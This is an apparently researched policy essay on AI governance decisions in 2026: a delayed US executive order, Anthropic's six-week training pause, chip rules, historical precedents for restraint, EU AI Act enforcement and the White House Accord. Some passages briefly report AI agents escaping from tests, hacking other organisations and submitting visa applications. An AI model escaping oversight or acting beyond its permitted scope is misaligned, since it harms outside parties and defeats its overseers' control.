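On 21 May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Anthropic had limited the release of a model called Mythos because of its hacking ability, and officials had spent weeks negotiating a response. Under the draft, developers could volunteer their most advanced models for government testing up to 90 days before release. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, point out that the draft expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. About three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already on their way to Washington, the White House called off the signing. Trump told reporters that the US was leading China and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead.

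Sacks had left his White House post in March, but he telephoned Trump that morning. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks had earlier indicated he would not oppose the plan. He now warned that voluntary review would work like a licensing regime and slow companies down. Kahn says that Elon Musk and Zuckerberg, whose companies develop advanced models, made similar calls. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* quotes Musk denying this and saying that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that all three men spoke to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, which could fit Musk's account if his call came late enough. Semafor reported that the industry's campaign succeeded because it found allies at the National Economic Council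 and in the vice president's office.

Trump's decision clearly meets the first two parts of the test for a decision point. He had the authority, and the alternative was an order that had already been written. He also had the means of knowing about the danger, because his own officials could tell him. But his decision changed the outcome less than the drama around it might suggest. After a 12-day delay, he signed an order on 2 June that was almost identical except that the maximum review window had shrunk from 90 days to 30, according to LaCasse in *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

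It is less clear how much competition with China influenced Trump's refusal to sign the order. One of Axios's sources said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, the competition was a respectable excuse for something he already wanted to do. Either way, it did not compel him to refuse, because it was much the same 12 days later, when he signed nearly the same order.

Business competition did not push every company the same way either. Anthropic and OpenAI, which had the models most likely to need testing, both supported the order. A structural theorist might answer that companies in the lead have less to fear from testing than those trying to catch up, which would explain both positions. Voters' wishes evidently did not decide the matter. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that favours regulation, 79% of Republican voters wanted the government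 to test AI models before release.

### Sorting risks by who is responsible

It took several journalists to establish who did what in May. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell proposed a more systematic way to ask about responsibility in *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of AI risks to society as a whole. They ask whose actions led to a risk, whether those actors were unified, and whether they acted deliberately. The answers give six types:

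1. **Diffusion of responsibility.** Many people build and use the technology, and nobody in particular answers for the result.
2. **Bigger than expected.** A system has a large effect that its makers did not expect, for instance by escaping from a laboratory.
3. **Worse than expected.** The makers wanted a large effect and mistakenly thought it would be good.
4. **Wilful indifference.** The makers know about the harm but carry on for profit or influence.
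5. **Criminal weaponization.** Criminals use AI to do harm on purpose.
6. **State weaponization.** Governments use it in war or against their own people.

Only diffusion of responsibility has no obvious person or group to hold accountable. Critch and Russell illustrate it with a story, much like gradual disempowerment, in which automated companies come to trade mainly with each other and use up resources that people need to live.

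To use the taxonomy, people have to specify what the word "accident" leaves vague. The attack on Hugging Face was "bigger than expected" if the people who restarted the tests did not expect another escape, and closer to wilful indifference if they knew about the danger and accepted it. One weakness is that *TASRA* concentrates on the people who create and use AI, so it has no obvious place for a lobbyist who gets a rule weakened or the official who agrees to weaken it.

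*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* does include governments. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in a Delphi study, in which people answer separately, see the group's anonymous ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. For each of 24 risks, experts rated the responsibility of seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). They rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of experts per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

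Developers of general-purpose AI had a median score of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies on most risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly scored 2 or 3, although the experts considered them, along with users, the most vulnerable to almost every risk. Suppliers of data and computing power scored comparatively low, which is odd given that Biden's officials thought chips were the best place to slow China down. The category may be too broad, since a company that sells data has much less control over AI development than one that owns the computers.

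The experts thought the race was at least partly within human control. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics by 2030 at about 17% if companies and governments went on as before. A catastrophe could mean over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. With pragmatic precautions, their estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk. The researchers caution that risks with high starting estimates had more room to fall.

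The responsibility scores also don't show who could change the outcome. The researchers defined responsibility as a mix of obligation, capability and causal influence, and did not ask about each separately. A government could score 5 because it ought to act, even if acting would have little effect. The categories don't name anyone, either. The researchers worry about an "accountability sink", in which responsibility shared by many actors ends up belonging to none. They also worry about developers pressing governments for weaker rules. The events of May fit that worry fairly well, although two leading developers supported the order.

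### When choices matter more than usual

People in charge may be able to change little at one moment and a great deal at another. In 2007 the political scientists Giovanni Capoccia and R. Daniel Kelemen defined a critical juncture as a period when people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect a particular outcome. The period must be short compared with how long its effects last. A period can be critical for one institution and routine for another, so it makes little sense to ask whether 2026 is a critical juncture for AI in general.

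They suggested two measures. One is temporal leverage, the length of the effects divided by the length of the juncture. If officials settle a rule in two weeks and it lasts ten years, the temporal leverage is about 260. The other is the probability jump, which is how much the probability of the eventual outcome rises from its lowest point during the juncture to the juncture's end.

Capoccia and Kelemen also argued that a juncture need not lead to change. If people seriously considered an alternative and rejected it, their choice may have mattered a great deal even though nothing changed. This especially matters for AI policy, where many important decisions are decisions not to make a rule.

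Historians can estimate these quantities afterwards, but people living through a juncture need signs they can see at the time. The definition suggests some:

- Someone with authority has more than one worked-out option on the desk.
- Well-informed people disagree about what will happen, or change their forecasts within days.
- A few people can settle the matter.
- The choice will soon be hard to reverse, because companies will sign contracts or build data centres that depend on it.

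May 2026 had the first three signs: a draft was ready, many people in Washington thought the signing was certain, and a few conversations were enough to stop it. But the postponement had very little temporal leverage because it was easy to reverse, as Trump showed 12 days later. The cut from 90 days to 30 could have much more if later governments keep it.

Frazier and Rozenshtein think the next three years will probably be the "inflection point" for AI. They may be right, but people in many periods have thought their own time was decisive, and the feeling that time is running out also helps make the race narrative persuasive. One partial check is to have forecasters regularly estimate the chance that Congress will require safety tests by 2030. If their estimates move a lot after a single vote or meeting, individual choices probably matter a great deal at the moment, while if they hardly move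 whoever wins, the obstacle is probably somewhere else.

### Why such people succeed

Someone who favours structural explanations can accept all of these names and still think that, if the incentives that selected these people would also select their replacements, it is more useful to ask why such people succeed. The answers are likely to involve how the system is designed, including who can phone a president, how candidates pay for their campaigns, and what a politician gains by mentioning China.

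The history of the race narrative gives this reply considerable support. The narrative outlasted a change of president and a reversal of chip policy, and people with opposing interests found it useful. One specialist told Liu it was an "open secret" in Washington that you could get anything done by attaching the word China to it. Money also helps sustain the narrative. A political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz raised over $100 million to support candidates friendly to AI and oppose policies that it says would help China. Sacks kept his influence even after he gave up his job, so his leaving office was plainly not enough.

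But selection explains much less about the timing and content of particular decisions. It helps explain why Trump had advisers who disliked regulation, but not why Sacks accepted the order and then opposed it, or why Trump refused to sign in May and signed in June. The same incentives were present throughout. A different adviser might have let the 90 days stand, which would have mattered to the people testing the models.

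The structural question also leads back to people who can act. Frazier and Rozenshtein blame a fault in the system, the lack of any reliable process for settling disagreements about advanced AI, and conclude that stability will have to come from Congress. Its members vote by name, and if they wrote a review period into law, a president could not shorten it after a telephone call.

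## Whether one actor's restraint changes the outcome

A legislator can vote for a review period and the bill can still fail, just as an executive can delay a model and a rival can release an equally dangerous one a month later. Both had a real choice, but it may have made very little difference to the outcome. That difference is the hardest of the four parts of a decision point to establish, because it depends on what other people would have done.

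### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose developer A is going to reach some dangerous capability in month 10 and developer B in month 12. If A waits a month and a half, it still gets there first, in month 11.5, and the capability is delayed by the full month and a half. If A waits three months, B gets there first, in month 12, so the capability is delayed by only two months and A's third month of waiting adds nothing. In general, if A leads by *g* months and waits *d* months, the first arrival is delayed by the smaller of *g* and *d*.

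If only B waits, by contrast, the first arrival doesn't move, because A still gets there in month 10. But if both wait three months, the first arrival moves to month 13, a month later than A could achieve by waiting alone. So a follower may be right that stopping alone would achieve nothing, but stopping together with the leader could still add to the delay.

In practice, A can only guess its lead. If the lead is equally likely to be any length from zero to four months, waiting a month and a half delays the first arrival by about 1.2 months on average, and waiting three months delays it by about 1.9. The first weeks of waiting are the most likely to delay the first arrival, because another actor is less likely to have got there by then. Even if someone else would do it, they would often do it only later, and the extra time may be useful.

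The example's main weakness is that it holds B's date fixed, when B may depend on A's work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil (train their own models on) and weaker algorithms to steal. Suppose each month A waits delays B by half a month. If A waits three months, it arrives in month 13 and B in month 13.5, so the first arrival is delayed by the full three months. A could wait up to four months without B overtaking it.

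B may also react to the delay. It could take A's caution as evidence of danger and slow down too, or copy A because staff and customers like careful companies. Or it could see a chance to get ahead and speed up, as the laggard does in one version of Roussel and colleagues' model. If A's customers and engineers move to B during the delay, B may arrive earlier than month 12.

The harm also depends on more than the date of arrival. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), made much the same point as Tan, that a developer who expects to be safer than its rival has a reason to go first. If the developer is right, this is a good argument against waiting longer than its lead, but not against waiting six weeks with a lead of three months.

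### Six weeks at Anthropic

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced a delay of about that length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), starts from the decision-level premise that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

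Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft. No incident prompted the decision, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models' capabilities to alignment and other safety work, Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

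Amodei added an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Other research will continue during that time. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance.

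Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Simple arithmetic supports this if Anthropic is in the lead. If its lead were three months, a six-week pause would delay the first arrival of a dangerous capability by the full six weeks.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, got a very different answer. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the group's model gives a median of two to three days for the training delay's effect on dangerous capabilities. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

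The figure is small mainly because Anthropic has delayed a training run, not the research behind it. Staff keep looking for better methods with the models they already have. When the run begins in January, they can use six more weeks of discoveries, so the model arrives later but should be better than the November version would have been. Much of the loss is the help the new model would have given researchers during those six weeks. If that help would have made research 6% faster (an invented number), they lose about two and a half days of work over the 42 days.

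AI already gives Anthropic considerable help. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, an evaluation group, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic still has every model that produces this speed-up during the delay.

Anthropic lost only two to three days because it made up most of the lost progress by continuing its research. The small loss therefore doesn't prove that one company cannot slow AI because its rivals will replace it. A company that stopped both research and training for six weeks would lose much closer to six weeks, and only then would the size of its lead start to matter.

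Other measures do much better in the same group's models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to test Amodei's waiting period, including the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimated the effect of capping the share of computing power that companies may spend on making AI more capable.

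| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
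| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |

The 14-day wait is a third as long as the training delay but has a much larger effect, because it applies to each new model and slows the research itself. But even 60 days of waiting per model adds up to only about four months, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The cap is by far the most restrictive measure. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company that spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research, a 15% cap would cut the computing power for that research by more than three quarters.

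These numbers are better for comparing measures than for predicting dates. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses a model derived from the AI Futures Project's, but assumes that AI improves much more slowly at judging whether a good test score reflects real value, which is one part of research judgement. That change alone moved the forecast for automating nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. Anthropic's six weeks would presumably also matter more in a model that gave more importance to bigger training runs and less to clever research.

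Some critics wanted far more restraint, whatever the model. Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through fog near the Grand Canyon, and had taken Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he revised that figure to 85. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so in his view American companies could not make the risk that small without an agreement with China, even if they all acted together. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an agreement.

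Six weeks is almost nothing by this standard, which is only about the date. But Anthropic said it wanted the time for security and alignment. If the model it trains in January is much harder to steal, a thief is less likely to wipe out the company's lead overnight. If the model is also better aligned, the danger falls even if the model arrives only three days late. Nobody outside the company can check either result yet.

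### Did rivals respond?

Amodei argues that a company can set an example that others will imitate, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own strategy, but the mechanism is believable because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers.

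Amodei also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes this the main objection, arguing that Anthropic's example leads others to copy its safety practices but also to race to superintelligence. If those practices are still far from good enough, as Mowshowitz thinks, their spread doesn't make up for the added racing. He also notes that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei accepts this but thinks the effect is weaker.

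OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 is the nearest thing to a test, and the order of events complicates it. OpenAI had slowed down first, with the pause in training that followed the attack on Hugging Face. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the pause on 18 August, the same day as OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. By 11 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Amodei published his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that weekend. Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, as Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*

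Altman was considering a pause before Amodei called for one in public, and OpenAI had its own security failures to worry about, so Anthropic's example deserves little credit for OpenAI's slowdown. Still, rivals don't always speed up when one company slows down. Two of the leading companies slowed some of their training within about four months of each other, and both said that doing so hurt them competitively.

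On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that the leading labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and loosen the limits as safeguards improve. OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind. The essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The proposal responds to the problem of replaceability, but it is not yet a commitment that a rival could rely on.

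A rival also has to believe that the restraint is real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the company were using the announcement as cover, somebody inside would probably say so. Without verification, a delay gives rivals only slightly more information than a public statement would. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes a more dependable check, in which companies would report how they use their computing power and outside auditors would verify the reports. Such evidence could change what both sides do if each would hold back once it trusted the other.

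Karpf thinks Anthropic was winning the race in September, and he sees this as a reason not to let it set the pace. But only the leader can delay the first arrival by slowing down alone, and it also has the most to lose by doing so.

### Decisions at bottlenecks

Some decisions are harder to replace because nobody else can supply what they control. On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed his order on voluntary testing, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the withdrawal and reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its title calls the result a de facto licensing system.

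No rival could have cancelled the department's order, and Anthropic could not escape it by arguing that other companies sold similar models. If an Anthropic executive had withdrawn the same two models voluntarily, a colleague, the board or an investor might have pushed to bring them back. In this sense the officials were much less replaceable than the company's managers.

The order's effect on the danger is less certain. It removed two products from the market, but customers could buy from someone else. It didn't undo the training, and Anthropic knew as much about building such models on 1 July as on 12 June. An official with sole authority over a decision can still use it on something easy to replace. The order would matter more if it made developers expect the government to intervene, and so test more carefully before releasing models.

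Chips are a better bottleneck, because training a frontier model requires large numbers of them and few companies can make the best ones. Chinese labs had got round the American export controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

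Before the rule, a data-centre owner who turned away a Chinese lab would probably have lost the business to a competitor. Because the rule applies to all owners, refusing no longer sends the customer elsewhere, except where someone evades the rule.

Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That would add roughly six months to each release, compared with two or three days for Anthropic's training delay. The comparison is rough because Moonshot's figure is an expectation reported by anonymous sources, and the company may keep some of its access or find other chips.

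If American companies are ahead, a rule that slows Moonshot does not delay the first arrival of a dangerous capability. It lengthens the American lead, which gives American developers more time to wait without China overtaking them. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that they can wait, because America's real advantage is about nine times as much computing power as China has, not a few months of research. The longer lead reduces the risk only if someone decides to use it for caution. American companies could just as easily use it to race each other, since each one's closest competitor is another American company that the rule does not slow down.

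The officials who wrote the chip rule had more influence over the outcome than any one data-centre owner, and probably more than Amodei had over his six weeks. A structural theorist could reply that any administration worried about China would have written something similar. That may be true of chip controls in general, but it is harder to believe of this loophole, which earlier officials had left open.

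### When people held back before

Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that people restrain valuable technologies far more often than talk of unstoppable progress suggests. Her examples include nuclear power, genetically modified crops and much medical research. She notes that American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium was killing about half a million people a year worldwide. This is a strong counterexample to the idea that a useful technology always gets built, but it also shows that restraint can be a terrible mistake.

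In the best-known case of scientists halting their own research, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere in July 1974 to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers appear to have complied until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines the following year, and relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

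The pause lasted about seven months and barely slowed the field. It mainly changed how people worked afterwards, which is roughly what Amodei says he wants from six weeks. But Berg had advantages that Amodei lacks. The field was small, its members knew one another, and there was almost no industry. Most American researchers also depended on grants from the same few public agencies, which could enforce the rules once they existed.

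Human cloning has had a longer pause. When scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep, many people expected a cloned baby within a few years, but nobody has produced a verified one. This restraint has held without a treaty signed by every country. Dozens of countries banned the practice, but the United States has never passed a federal ban and the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration.

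How much credit restraint deserves is debatable. Cloning was dangerous and unreliable (Dolly was the only success from 277 reconstructed eggs), and few people wanted a cloned child badly enough to take the risk. Editing human embryos is a harder test, because parents might pay a lot for healthier children. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. This broke a widely shared norm, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Other scientists did not rush to follow him. A single defection need not start a race if almost everyone else condemns it and a government is prepared to punish it.

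The Manhattan Project is much less encouraging. The Hungarian physicist Leó Szilárd helped start it by drafting the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb. By 1942 the German army had given up on building one in time for the war. In November 1944 American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left the project at the end of the year. Almost all his colleagues stayed, and they tested a bomb in July 1945.

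Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project made no visible difference to the date of the first bomb, because others could do his work. A decision by leaders in Washington to stop would probably have delayed it by at least four years, since the Soviet Union, the next country to build a bomb, didn't test one until 1949, even with the help of stolen American designs. Germany had dropped out of the race by the time Rotblat left, but officials continued the project for other reasons, including defeating Japan and, for some, intimidating the Soviet Union.

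Szilárd had tried restraint too, asking fellow physicists in early 1939 to keep their results on chain reactions secret. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway, and the effort collapsed. In 1940 Szilárd and Enrico Fermi withheld a measurement suggesting that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists got a discouraging result from their own graphite and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much that slowed them, but withholding one result at the right moment may have achieved more than asking a whole field for secrecy.

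Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, compares Szilárd with Daniel Ellsberg in *Are you really in a race?* (2022). Ellsberg worked on nuclear war planning at the RAND Corporation around 1960, when he and his colleagues believed the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. In 1961 he learned that the Soviets had four, while the US had about forty. Both men were intelligent and deeply worried about catastrophe, but they were wrong about their rival. Belfield argues that such mistakes helped produce the arms race they feared.

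An actor who claims to be replaceable is making a factual claim about a rival, and Belfield's cases show that well-informed people can get such claims badly wrong. This applies more to the supposed Chinese race to superintelligence than to the race between American companies. It is public knowledge that OpenAI and Google are building advanced models, although it is much harder to know how close their unreleased models are to being dangerous.

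The usual reply to Grace, and a good one, is that the incentives to build AI are stronger than in any of these cases. In 1974 nobody was making a fortune from recombinant DNA, and cloned babies would never have transformed an economy or an army. But Anthropic raised $81 billion on 19 November 2026, in the largest stock-market debut on record. Grace answers partly that incentives depend on what people believe about the danger, since an AI likely to kill its owners is worth nothing to them. That weakens the incentive only if the owners believe it, and many of them think the danger is real but manageable.

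Eleven days after the debut, Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model. A company under strong incentives can evidently still show some restraint, at least when it loses only a few days of progress. The incentives against the larger measures in the table, such as those that would lose a year of research, are stronger. Where restraint lasted, somebody could usually withhold money or punish a defector. Berg's colleagues needed grants, and He Jiankui went to prison. If Anthropic drops its 14-day wait next spring, it may lose some trust and a few recruits, but it will not have broken any law.

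## Which accounts yield measures that governments and companies can use

Anthropic's 14-day wait has an owner and a fixed length, but the company can drop it whenever it likes. Other measures have the full force of law behind them, and nobody has used them yet. Five criteria help to judge how usable a lever is:

1. **A named actor.** Some office or body has the authority to take the measure. "Society" and "the industry" do not count.
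2. **An existing instrument.** The actor can use a law, contract, budget or company procedure that is already there.
3. **A date.** The actor must use it by a certain day, or at a certain event such as a release.
4. **An expected effect.** Somebody can say what the measure would change, and roughly by how much.
5. **Survival.** The measure outlasts the people who introduced it, even if their successors dislike it.

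The 14-day wait meets the first four criteria but not the fifth. Most proposals against gradual disempowerment fail the first, because Kulveit and colleagues rarely say who should carry them out.

Few measures meet all five, because when one person can adopt a measure quickly, a successor can usually undo it quickly. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI made companies share safety test results with the government, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) noted. The European Union's AI Act took much longer, but no new commissioner can cancel the Act alone. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021 and gained its powers over the most advanced models in August 2026.

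### Three remedies for under-tested agents

Take the pressure to release agents before anyone has tested them properly, as in the hospital case. Each account recommends something different:

| | Accident account | Structural account | Decision-level account |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation** | Simulate outages and impossible tasks; monitor what agents change | A legal minimum testing period for every seller | One named officer signs each release and may refuse; the board sees the test results |
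| **Named actor** | Partly: the developer's engineers, who may lack authority to delay a release | Partly: the legislature, where hundreds of members share the decision | Yes: the board, which appoints the officer |
| **Existing instrument** | Yes: companies already run tests and monitors | Partly: the EU has a law to build on, but the US Congress would have to pass one | Yes: a board resolution |
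| **Date** | Partly: before release, but a sales deadline can cut the tests short | Partly: a law has a start date, but nobody has to pass it by a given day | Yes: at every release |
| **Expected effect** | Large for faults that somebody thought to simulate, small for the rest | Large, if inspectors can tell a real test from a token one | Moderate: the officer can stop this release but not a rival's |
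| **Survival** | Partly: the tools remain, but managers can cut the time for using them | Yes: repeal takes another vote | No: the next board can withdraw the power |

These scores are rough judgements, and adding them up would be misleading. The signed release scores highest because a board could adopt it next week, but it leaves the pressure unchanged, and an officer who keeps refusing may lose the job to someone who will sign. A legal minimum would remove much of the reward for skipping tests, but a legislature might never pass one. In the hospital case, the health ministry drafted a similar rule and then shelved it.

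The remedies also depend on one another. Without the tests, the officer would have nothing to sign, and the law stops a rival from profiting when the officer refuses to sign. Without an officer who is accountable for the result, a company could meet an eight-week minimum by leaving the agent idle for five of those weeks.

### What the European Commission can do

The AI Act has imposed duties on the developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, since August 2025. But for the first year the Commission could not investigate a suspected breach, fine a company or order it to correct the breach. The Commission gained these powers on 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

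According to European Commission guidance, developers must tell the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced AI models, and must assess and reduce that model's "systemic risks". In the EU's AI Act, "systemic" means that a harm is large enough to affect the EU as a whole, not that its cause is structural.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. If these do not settle its concerns, it can demand documents, examine the model and require the company to reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Next Web reports that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

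A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the ceiling would be €1.2 billion. The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million.

The law draws on all three accounts. Examining models and ordering safeguards are remedies for accidents. Applying the duties to every developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based, is a structural remedy, because it keeps careful companies from losing European customers to careless ones. Fines depend on a finding about the company's decisions, because the Commission can impose them only if the company acted "intentionally or negligently", as the law is quoted in *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Officials would have to show what the company knew or should have known,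 but not which employee knew it, so a company could pay a fine without anyone learning who had approved the test.

The Commission has used very little of this so far. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. On 4 December a spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January.

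The larger obstacle is that the Act exempts research. Both companies' agents escaped during tests, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those escapes. Bloomberg's sources suggested getting around the exemption by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission loses that argument, a developer will have stricter legal duties in Europe for an agent it sells than for a stronger one it is still testing.

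The powers have a named actor and an instrument, and they are likely to remain in force, but the Commission has no deadline for opening a case. Their effect also depends partly on staffing. In a study, the think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The law could also change. The EU amended it in July 2026 to postpone duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but did not change the powers over general-purpose models.

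### The White House Accord

The United States has done roughly the reverse, with firm dates and no legal force. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

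- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they stay aligned
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent auditor from outside the company
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

The Accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December. They are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each company only "will aim to" have its board committee meet by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor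 model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still have no completed audit by the summer.

The task force's work has been mostly preparation. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that it first acted after a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. Its leaders then warned companies that they would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents. On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February, for settling how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report on AI risk but discussed no new laws or rules. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) explains that Emil Michael, a defence department official, is responsible for building a system through which companies report breaches.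 That may prove the most useful part of the work, because it gives a named person a definite task.

The Accord's internal controls deal with accidents, while the auditor and board committee deal with decisions. They give people outside the product team the job of finding faults and following them up. Competition gets much less attention. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories and that the Accord has no enforcement mechanism. The Accord could still help if the companies are in a trust dilemma, but only if they learn what one another's auditors find. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted in the same article, wanted legal liability, regulation and a change in "the race dynamics".

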